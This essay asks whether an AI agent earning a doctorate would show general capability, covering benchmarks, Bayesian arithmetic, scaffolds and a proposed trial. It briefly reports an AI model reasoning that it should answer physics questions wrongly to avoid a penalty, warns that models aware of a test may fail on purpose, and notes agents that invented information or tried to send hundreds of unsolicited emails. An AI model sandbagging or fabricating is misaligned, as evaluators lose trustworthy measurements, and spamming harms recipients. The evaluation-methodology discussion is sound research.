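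CEO-Bench tests a longer chain of decisions, though only in a simulation. An agent starts with $1 million and runs a fictional start-up for 500 days. It writes Python code to set prices and budgets, plan the marketing and search the company's databases for signs of trouble, and its earlier decisions affect the later ones. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with. Every model tested did worse than a simple program following fixed rules, so a much better result was possible. The stronger agents wrote sophisticated forecasts of customer losses and future cash. The shadow evaluations showed a similar pattern, with agents doing the technical work well but making poor decisions about the project. Newer models might do better.

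In Project Vend, which began in June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a real business, a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. Kapoor and colleagues report that it managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over several weeks, at first using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People could manipulate it, and it was bad at setting priorities. Poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts cost it nearly all its revenue. In the second phase, which used newer models and more locations, Anthropic reported that Claudius made a profit every week, but staff at The Wall Street Journal still talked it into giving everything away.

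A shop's customers can test an agent's judgement in ways a benchmark can't, because they keep trying until something works. Journalists and opponents would do the same to a candidate for office, but a doctoral student mostly deals with people who want the project to succeed.

AI Village, run by the group AI Digest since April 2025, tests whether several agents can work together on an open-ended goal. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. Their projects have included raising money for charity, organising a real event and finding subscribers for a newsletter. For much of 2025 the agents made things up, misjudged their own progress and got stuck in loops. Agents from late 2025 were noticeably better at avoiding these problems.

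Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent, Luna, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna has to make a profit, and its job includes choosing products, designing the brand and hiring human employees. If Luna runs the shop for the full lease, the shop's records will be some of the first evidence of how an agent manages one project for three years, the normal length of a British doctorate.

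## What would success show about general capability?

A person who earns a doctorate can usually do many other things. Most people would trust a friend with a PhD in chemistry to plan a complicated trip, fill in a tax form or learn to run a small shop, although her examiners never tested any of this. If the same inference held for models, a model that earned a doctorate could also do most other things that capable people do.

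### Why the inference works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the research since then. The correlations between tests are overwhelmingly positive, and a single factor, which psychologists call g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers who calculate g from different sets of tests get nearly the same ranking of people. A person's g also predicts how far they get in education and how well they do their job, so a person's doctorate is decent evidence about abilities the degree didn't test.

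Psychologists disagree about why these abilities correlate. Some think g is a real capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, which would produce the same correlations without a single underlying capacity. The inference about the chemist works either way, because the correlation is reliable in people. But without knowing why abilities go together in people, we can't assume they also go together in a machine.

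### Models' scores go together too

The evidence for general capability at first looks even stronger in models. Krakauer analyzed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks as if they were people's test scores, and one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found that even benchmarks from different categories rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.79 within a category.

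However, these figures describe differences between models, so they can't show whether any one model is similarly capable across different tasks. Suppose each new pocket calculator is faster than the last at both multiplication and square roots. The two speeds rise together, but no calculator can read a map. Likewise, if all current models lack an ability that no benchmark in the set tests, the correlations will be just as high.

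The models also aren't a random sample. Early ones were bad at everything and later ones are good at nearly everything, which is enough to produce high correlations. Krakauer used four benchmarks to compare models from the same period. The main factor explained 92% of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The later figure is based on only four models, so the fall may be due to chance.

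Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. We would need to be in a deep world to infer from a model's doctorate that it could do other tasks well, because in a contingent world a model is good only at what developers have paid to train.

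Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After it removed the main factor, the largest remaining pattern was that some models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these were Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the models are now old.

### Uneven abilities

Many researchers call the unevenness of models' abilities "jaggedness", a term that comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

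The agents in the shadow evaluations were uneven in this way. They worked out why four rented machines kept crashing, but they exceeded the nine-page limit in their instructions. Few people who can diagnose such crashes would fail to keep to a page limit, so an examiner who saw a student do the diagnosis wouldn't think to check whether the student could follow the limit.

One explanation is that training data leave a lot out. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that models learn mostly from what people write and do, which rarely records the thinking behind it. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter says that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from published opinions and never see the unwritten reasons that often settle a case. If this is right, a model should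 do best at the parts of a doctorate that leave a written record. Theses and published proofs are plentiful, but few researchers write down why they dropped an idea.

### Is a doctorate a valid test of generality?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the articles presented any evidence of it. They divide the concept into several parts, which apply to a doctorate roughly as follows:

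- **Content validity** asks whether the test covers every important part of the ability. A doctorate covers planning, reasoning, writing and recovery from mistakes, but within one subject. It hardly touches negotiation or dealing with people who want you to fail.
- **Ecological validity** asks whether the test resembles real life. A doctorate is real life, whereas fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
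- **Predictive validity** asks whether the result predicts later performance. For people it does. For models there are no data, since none has earned a doctorate.
- **Convergent and discriminant validity** ask whether the result agrees with other tests of the same ability and differs from tests of other abilities. A doctorate in mathematics might agree so closely with mathematics benchmarks that it would say little about anything else.

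Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring only the ability in question. A doctorate does this badly because the result also depends on the supervisor, the funding and the university's rules. They also warn against convenient samples. The AIME, for instance, uses numbers that suit a competition without calculators, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles larger ones. A supervisor who picks a thesis problem because it looks solvable creates a similar bias, which is harmless for training a student but matters if the thesis is meant to measure a model's ability.

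### How much a success should change your mind

Bayes' rule turns these doubts into numbers. Call a model "general" if it can do most of what a capable person can do at a computer, and "narrow" if it can't. This is a crude division, since generality comes in degrees, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The belief that a model is general, after it succeeds, is:

P(general | success) = P(general) × P(success | general) / [P(general) × P(success | general) + P(narrow) × P(success | narrow)]

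Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is general, and that a general model would have a 60% chance of earning a doctorate. If a narrow model would have a 30% chance, success raises your 20% estimate to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. If a narrow model would have only a 3% chance, success raises it to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.024), or 83%.

The result depends on the ratio between the two chances of success, which is 2 in one case and 20 in the other. The table adds more cases. All the chances in it are made up for illustration.

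| Kind of test | Chance for a general model | Chance for a narrow model | Belief after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field that suits narrow models | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| A field that doesn't | 60% | 3% | 83% |
| The same field, with a supervisor who catches errors | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The same field, no supervisor, best of ten attempts | over 99% | 26% | 49% |
| Laboratory work with no robot or technician | 6% | 3% | 33% |

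How much a doctorate would show probably depends most on the field. Models have already proved theorems well beyond the level of an ordinary thesis, but agents running whole research projects still make poor decisions. A narrow model could therefore have a good chance of earning a doctorate in combinatorics, so success there would now be only weak evidence of general capability. A history thesis that required months of judging unreliable sources would be better evidence. A harder test isn't always more informative, though. Nearly every model, general or not, would fail at laboratory work without hands, so a rare success there would show no more than one in combinatorics.

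Automatic checking especially helps narrow models, because a program like Lean rejects bad arguments that the model can't recognise. When a research question has no such checker, the model has to judge the arguments itself.

Training on similar tasks has the same effect. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can raise a model's skill with enough training data. A developer seeking publicity could train a model on thousands of simulated doctorates, with simulated supervisors. The model might then earn a real doctorate and still fail at a job that a person could learn in an afternoon.

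Human help usually raises a narrow model's chances more than a general one's, because the help goes where the model is weakest. For example, Schwartz caught an error in the central formula of his paper with Claude, so a model that could not have caught it still ended up with a publishable result.

Hidden failures weaken the evidence, as they do with conference papers. Ten independent attempts raise a narrow model's chance of at least one success from 3% to 26%. If the developer admits that exactly one attempt in ten succeeded, the result is evidence that the model is narrow. A general model with a 60% chance of success per attempt would almost never fail nine times in ten, so your belief that the model is general should fall from 20% to well under 1%. This calculation is too extreme because real attempts by one model tend to fail in the same way, but a success rate is still far more informative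 than a single success.

Success at several unrelated tasks can together be strong evidence of general capability. If a general model is twice as likely as a narrow one to succeed at each task, and the results are independent for both kinds of model, five successes raise a 20% belief that the model is general to 89%. Training the model on all five tasks would break that independence and make the successes much weaker evidence.

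### The argument that models are already general

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current models already have general intelligence. They write that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

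In their argument, general intelligence requires enough breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each, with people as the standard for "enough". Erika Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, writes that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or has mastered every subject.

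They then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that frontier models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Their account of the top level is already out of date. Since then, an OpenAI model has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and Levent Alpöge has used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. At least in mathematics, very few people could have made those discoveries.

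On this view, a doctorate would be one more piece of evidence, but not a necessary one. All the evidence has to concern the same system, however. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) raises this problem in response to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Huang said that AGI had arrived and Brockman said "I do think we're there," but neither defined AGI. OpenAI had also just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it, so the proof is not evidence of what Astra can discover. The same problem applies to the stages of a doctorate. Different models have passed examinations, proved theorems and run experiments, but nobody has shown one model doing all three.

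*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a more careful test of generality, a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In December 2024, they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Ten completely separate systems don't count, and neither does a system built for a single task at great expense. Brundage would lose $20,000 and Marcus only $2,000, so the bet favours Brundage financially only if he is more than about 91% confident of winning. Some of the tasks are much harder than a doctorate, but their variety makes the list a better test of breadth.

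### Does it matter how the model did it?

Many philosophers objected to the comparison with people. Tim Maudlin wrote in the Daily Nous discussion that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible question, could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we judge people by their answers, we also know that they used an ordinary human brain. He compared this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not if you know that some of the apples in the shops are convincing fakes.

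By Bayes' rule, a good thesis is strong evidence that a person has wide ability, because a person without it would hardly ever write one. The same thesis is weaker evidence about a model trained on a large part of everything ever written, because such a model might more easily write one without wide ability. The objection that a look-up table could pass by using stored answers is weaker for a doctorate than for a conversation, because someone would have had to fill in the answer to a question that nobody had yet answered.

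Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that training a model to predict text completely explains its behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. This seems hasty. Knowing how a model was trained doesn't tell anyone whether it can finish a thesis, and Bergen says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Even a complete explanation wouldn't rule out intelligence, just as a full account of a chemist's neurons wouldn't show that she lacked it.

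Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that it is circular to build a system with certain tests in mind and then judge it by the same tests. This is a good point about conversation and examinations, which developers train for heavily. The objection applies less to an original result, since a model can't learn an answer in training that nobody has yet found.

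Other critics think the standard in the *Nature* comment is too low. Will Conner, another Daily Nous reader, suggests that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and his co-authors reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it only answered when people asked. Both could be right about different things. An oracle might know as much and reason as well as a professor, but it couldn't earn a doctorate unless someone else decided what to ask it next. A doctorate therefore tests Conner's requirement fairly directly, provided that the supervisor doesn't make the decisions. The post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so a system can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

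### A profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts the tests that psychologists use for each of the broad abilities in a standard theory of human intelligence. The assessment covers ten abilities, worth ten points each, and does not rely on a doctorate.

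| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores of zero for storing memories matter most for a doctorate. Neither model could remember the next day what it had learned unless it was in the text it received. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. One is to give the model a huge record of its earlier work. The researchers think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, and that relying on a long record fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated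 context.

An agent that earned a doctorate with the help of stored notes would test that claim. People also keep lab notebooks, and a university wouldn't fail a student for having a bad memory if the thesis was good. But the student could still start a new job without someone first designing a note-taking system for it. Todd describes the same problem from an employer's side in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that if an agent needs a scaffold that nobody has built yet, we don't have AGI yet.

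The total is easy to misread. Reynolds points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points, even though it may retain nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes the averaging so that strength in one area makes up less for weakness in another. A strict version, which multiplies the ten scores together, would give GPT-5 zero. This resembles the British rule that a candidate can't make up for a missing outcome with an excellent one.

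The scores are also old. In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety's website for *A Definition of AGI* still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and frontier models have improved a lot since GPT-5. But the agents in the shadow evaluations still lost track of their instructions within six days, so the diagnosis of weak memory may be less out of date than the scores.

### Learning quickly and having new ideas

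Some sceptics care less about what a model can do than about how much experience it needed. Children learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text a model reads. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but general capability includes unfamiliar tasks, and a slow learner is worse off on those.

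The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how fast a system learns something new. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played them, and the benchmark compares an AI's number of moves with the median for people who finished each level. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and published the report, had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

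Astra managed this with OpenAI's own software for preserving its reasoning between moves, scoring 99.9% at best. With a standard scaffold, which kept only the notes Astra chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. The difference is further evidence that memory is a weak point that good software can compensate for. Astra had also learned from a vast amount of data before it saw the games, so the comparison with children still holds. But we can no longer say that models in general need many examples to learn an unfamiliar task. ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals, unlike a research project.

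Others want evidence that models can produce new ideas. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted that models had solved some open problems in mathematics but said that this mostly showed an ability to search and recombine existing techniques. A reader of Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect models to produce original proofs. The new kind of code in the Unique Games proof has made both claims outdated.

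Two other points in the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues are stronger. They say that models depend on people to choose tasks and correct mistakes, which is still largely true of research projects. In a study they describe, people and models often gave news sources the same reliability rating, but people held back when the evidence was thin, while the models stayed confident. An examiner who saw only the ratings would have missed this difference, and overconfidence on thin evidence is much like what made the agent's TabPFN paper fail.

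### Would winning an election show the same thing?

Winning office would be weaker evidence of general capability than earning a doctorate, mainly because voters don't choose candidates by ability alone. A political candidate only has to beat the other candidates, rather than meet a standard as a doctoral candidate does. Party, money, a scandal on the other side or curiosity about a machine could decide the result. If a general model had a 10% chance of winning through a human proxy and a narrow but persuasive one had an 8% chance, a win would raise a 20% estimate that the model was general to only 24%.

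A narrow model might well be almost as successful in an election as a general one, because models are already better than expert humans at persuading people in typed conversations. The proxy and the campaign staff could supply most of what the model lacks, and voters would find it hard to tell who had decided what. Appointment is even weaker evidence of general capability, because Diella became a minister without passing any test of its ability to do the job.

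A campaign tests some abilities that a doctorate doesn't. The candidate has to respond to news within hours, keep the support of groups with incompatible demands, and deal with opponents who look for weaknesses. If the full record of a campaign showed that a model handled all this by itself, that would be good evidence of those abilities, even if the model lost.

Governing well would be better evidence of general capability than winning an election. A mayor has to work on budgets, staff disputes, floods and housing in the same month, and nobody can train a model on next year's crises. Success in office would still be hard to judge, since a town can prosper under a bad mayor. But a narrow model would be unlikely to both govern well and earn a doctorate, because the two require such different skills. If a general model were twice as likely as a narrow one to earn a doctorate, and ten times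 as likely to complete a successful term, doing both would raise the probability that a model is general from 20% to 83%.

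## What would failure show, and how should a trial be run?

A model can fail to earn a doctorate for reasons unrelated to its ability, just as a good student can run out of money. How much a failure should change your mind depends on how likely a capable model was to succeed. In the earlier made-up case, a general model has a 60% chance of earning a doctorate and a narrow one has a 3% chance. If you initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is general, failure lowers that to 9%. In laboratory work without a robot, where even a general model has a 6% chance, failure lowers it from 20% to 19.5%. If the university doesn't admit machines, both chances are zero and failure shows nothing about the model.

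### Performance and competence

Psychologists have a similar problem with babies and animals, who often can't show what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates competence (a system's underlying knowledge) from performance (what it does when tested). Babies drop their toys with no apparent regard for gravity, but this may only be because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers put on puppet shows, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on something, as if the floating surprised them, so they apparently did know about gravity.

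A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak English, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure was much better evidence about chimpanzees and language than their failure to speak, because his vocal tract couldn't explain it.

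Tests of language models can be unfair in the same way. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

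Doctoral students have supervisors, colleagues and years of training in what their field counts as a good result, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had six days and a written brief. A fair trial would have to give an agent comparable training and support, or at least record what it lacked.

### Six causes of failure

Most failed attempts probably have more than one cause. The table lists six, with the evidence that would point to each.

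| Cause | What the record would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The agent had the information, tools and time it needed, and still drew bad conclusions | Change the scaffold and the topic, and see whether the same kind of mistake returns |
| Poor elicitation | Crashes, missing tools, unclear instructions, or a budget that ran out during useful work | Fix the problem and run the attempt again |
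| Refusal | A refusal message, a closed account, or an agent that stops without explanation | Try a comparable model from a company that allows the task |
| Law or institutional rules | A decision that cites the candidate's legal status and not its work | Ask whether a much better model would have received the same decision |
| Distrust | Examiners or voters who object to a machine as such | Have other people judge the same work without knowing who produced it |
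| Ordinary failure | Setbacks that also stop capable people, such as a rival who publishes first | Compare with the share of people who fail at the same stage |

The final result rarely shows which cause was responsible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show this with a benchmark in which agents do customer service for an airline. Thirteen agents averaged 20.8% on a measure that requires success in all five attempts at a task. The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They read the logs, which record an agent's inputs, actions and outputs, and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Some had a correct answer that broke the airline's own policy, and others had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database. On the remaining 25 tasks,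 the agents averaged 40.0%.

Poor elicitation, or not getting a model to perform at its best, is the hardest cause of failure to separate from missing ability. METR (2024) suggests sorting an agent's failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. Real failures, such as bad reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

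The log gives some clues about which group a failure belongs to. An attentive person can usually spot a spurious failure without expert knowledge, and such failures tend to recur in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard its tasks are probably has a bad habit that a little training would remove. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, it more likely has poor judgement.

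Refusals can be hard to detect. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which a model says it won't do a task, from soft ones, in which it stops engaging. A benchmark normally scores both kinds as failures. A model may also fail on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

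METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of extra training would probably remove them. This makes sense for judging what a model could do, but an ordinary customer can't retrain it. OpenAI's decision to cut off VIC, the mayoral chatbot, reflected the company's rules, so it isn't evidence about GPT-4's ability to run a city.

People often overlook ordinary human failure because they judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias that Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". This bias is hard to correct for without a dropout rate for doctoral students.

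### When is a better scaffold only an excuse?

A model's defenders can use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away any failure. If an agent drops a good idea after one bad experiment, they can say the scaffold should have reminded it to try again. If the reminder doesn't help, they can say it was badly worded. Nobody can test every possible scaffold, so no result can refute the claim that the right one hasn't been found yet.

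One way to deal with this is to agree in advance when to stop. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators start with practice tasks, where they fix all the spurious failures and then work on the others. They can stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or when they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. In the real test they still fix spurious failures, but all other failures count against the model. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses, since it had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

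Repeated failure is informative as long as the scaffolds really differ. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability its scaffold is hiding, and that each new scaffold would have a 40% chance of revealing the ability if it exists. Your estimate should fall to 38% after one new scaffold fails, 18% after three and 7% after five. Failures with five versions of the same prompt would justify a much smaller change, because whatever made the first one fail would probably affect the others. It is better to vary the memory system, the budget, the amount of reasoning and the team that builds the scaffold.

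Recording how much work each improvement took also helps. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show what further engineering would achieve. If the first week of work on a scaffold doubles an agent's success rate, it is too early to attribute the remaining failures to the model. The scaffold is a much less likely explanation if three months of work on it add nothing.

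A scaffold can also supply the ability that a trial is meant to test. A general reminder to try a larger dataset before giving up on an idea would help with many projects, so it seems like fair elicitation. But a scaffold that names the right dataset for one thesis contains part of the research, and the person who wrote it deserves the credit for that part.

Firestone gives a good example of a failure that reasonable excuses don't explain. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network wasn't significantly better than chance after a million. The pictures were simple, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and the networks easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes touch. This was strong evidence that those networks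 lacked the ability, though it couldn't show that every later network would lack it too.

The shadow evaluations provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. METR suggests in its guidelines that an agent that stops too early may only need to know how much budget it has left. But the agents that left most of their credits unspent could check their spending at any time, and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use what remained. A different model in a different scaffold also made most of the same mistakes. Poor judgement therefore explains those models' failures better than poor elicitation does, though three runs with two scaffolds are too few to be sure.

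One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) objected that the experiment tested the model and scaffold together. Budgeting, keeping notes and deciding when a paper is good enough may depend on either. This is a fair objection to blaming the model for one failure. It gets weaker each time another team builds a different scaffold and the agent makes the same mistakes on a new topic, especially if capable people succeed under similar conditions.

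### Open-world evaluations and their limits

A trial of a whole doctorate would be an open-world evaluation, a term Kapoor and colleagues introduced in May 2026. In these tests, people may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. Scores can be too high partly because any task precise enough for automatic scoring is also precise enough for developers to train on. Test questions, or close copies of them, also get into training data. Scores can be too low when an agent that could do the task gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Benchmark tasks also have to be cheap to run, since nobody can spend $20,000 on each of several hundred tasks.

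Open-world evaluations avoid some of these problems and can show the best an agent is capable of, which gives institutions time to prepare. For example, Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app-store experiment four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in bulk.

The method also has serious drawbacks. Researchers can't repeat a run exactly, partly because the internet changes and may later contain hints or complete solutions. With only one or two runs, luck can affect the results more than the difference between two models does. Judging the work takes experts a lot of time, and a log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will probably miss things. When people help the agent, it can be hard to tell how much it did itself.

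These costs matter more for a failure than for a success, because a single failure shows only that the agent didn't do the task that time. A single success shows that the agent can do it at least sometimes, though it is little evidence of how often.

Evaluators can also choose tasks that make the agent look good. Publishing an app is a convenient goal because everyone can see whether it happened. Readers seldom learn which messier tasks the evaluators considered first. Sceptics can likewise choose tasks they expect an agent to fail. Kapoor and Narayanan want to bring "adversarial collaborators" into their core team to guard against their own bias. This seems like a good idea, particularly if the two sides choose the task together.

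Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for future evaluations:

- Say exactly what the test measures and what a success would imply. People disagreed sharply about Anthropic's C compiler partly because it was impressive as a long piece of work by agents and much less impressive as a compiler.
- Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did so.
- Analyse the logs and publish them, so that outsiders can check the conclusions.
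- Monitor the agent while it works. Agents in AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which is too late to discover afterwards.
- Do practice runs to find faults in the scaffold and the scoring.
- Report the cost, and if possible how success changes with the budget.

They also told their agent that it was in a test. Models increasingly detect this anyway, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that such awareness matters less in tests of ability than in tests of good behaviour, since an agent that completes a task has shown that it can. The argument doesn't extend to failure, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose, so evaluators need to check the log for signs of that.

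### A trial of a doctorate

A good trial could use a British doctorate in economic history, with research based on digitised archives. An agent could do all the work on a computer, and no proof checker like Lean could check the argument for it. It would have to decide which old records to trust and what they are evidence for, which would test the judgement that agents have lacked in other research. A supporter and a sceptic of research by AI could each list ten broad areas, and the university would draw three at random from the areas both accept, so that neither side could pick a convenient topic.

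**Attempts.** The evaluators would announce six attempts in advance, all with the same model. Two teams would each build a scaffold and use it once in each of the three areas. If all six failed in the same way, a single bad scaffold or unlucky topic would be a less likely explanation. The model's developer would have to agree to allow the task and keep the same version available throughout. The evaluators would publish the rules and their predictions before the trial started.

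Each agent would get what a new student gets, such as the department's handbook, library access, recent theses and the official standard for the degree. It would not get a research question, because finding one is part of the doctorate. Each team would first run its scaffold on a master's-length project in a different area and fix any spurious failures. The two teams could then try to improve each other's scaffolds before both stop making changes.

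**Time and budget.** Each attempt would last up to a year instead of the usual three, because agents work quickly and the degree depends on outcomes. The agents in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 of model credits for six days, or $500 a day. At that rate, a year would cost about $180,000 per attempt and $1.1 million for all six, excluding staff costs. The evaluators should publish what each agent had produced at several levels of spending, since a failure after spending $20,000 would show less than one after spending $180,000.

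A supervisor would meet each agent for an hour every two weeks, as they might with a student. The supervisor could criticise, ask questions and suggest reading, but could not choose the research question, write text or repair the analysis. A separate assistant would handle tasks that need a person, such as signing forms or asking an archive for a missing scan. The agent would need the assistant's approval before contacting anyone outside the trial.

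The team would log every intervention, recording the time, the reason and the exact words or action. Someone outside the team would then put each one into one of four categories: required by the rules, caused by faulty equipment, caused by the agent's mistake, or intellectual help. The classification can change the headline result. In the app-store experiment, people stepped in five times, but Kapoor and colleagues counted only one intervention against the agent. They admit that treating a software crash as an equipment failure was a judgement call.

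The comparison would include six PhD students in the same field who are about to submit their theses. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching the human and machine tests as closely as possible, so the students would also log their supervision and hand in their notes and data. These students are an unusually successful group because they have already lasted several years of a doctorate, so the university would also publish how many of those who started with them had left, and at what stage.

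Two examiners who had not taught any of the candidates would read each thesis. They would know that machines had written some of the theses, but not which ones. They would write a report on each thesis and guess whether its author was a person. If they guessed no better than chance, their reports would be unlikely to reflect distrust of machines. An auditor would check a random sample of references and figures in every thesis against the original sources.

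The viva would follow and could be an ordinary spoken examination. Typed answers would hide which candidates were machines but put the students in an unnatural situation. Instead, the examiners would record one verdict before the viva and another after it, and other historians would then rate anonymous transcripts. If the examiners marked machines down for answers that these historians rated as highly as the students' answers, the likely reason would be distrust of machines.

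The university, supervisors, examiners and students would have to agree to the trial in advance. The students would receive their degrees through the normal process, so the trial could not harm them, and the evaluators would pay them for the second viva. The university would also have to decide beforehand whether a successful agent would get a degree or only a statement that its work met the standard. A statement would be enough to answer the question about ability.

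The evaluators would classify each attempt as follows:

| Result | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent chooses its own question, the examiners pass the thesis and viva with at most minor corrections, the audit finds no invented evidence, and the only intellectual help is the supervision the rules allow |
| Partial success | The examiners ask for major corrections, or the thesis fails but contains a chapter they consider publishable, or the thesis passes after extra intellectual help |
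| Failure | The agent had a working scaffold and enough budget, but produced nothing that meets the conditions for success or partial success |
| No result | A refusal, a change in the rules or a fault in the equipment ended the attempt, and the evaluators could not restart it |

The "no result" category could become another way to excuse failures, so the outside person who sorts the interventions should also decide when it applies. The evaluators would report every attempt, including those with no result.

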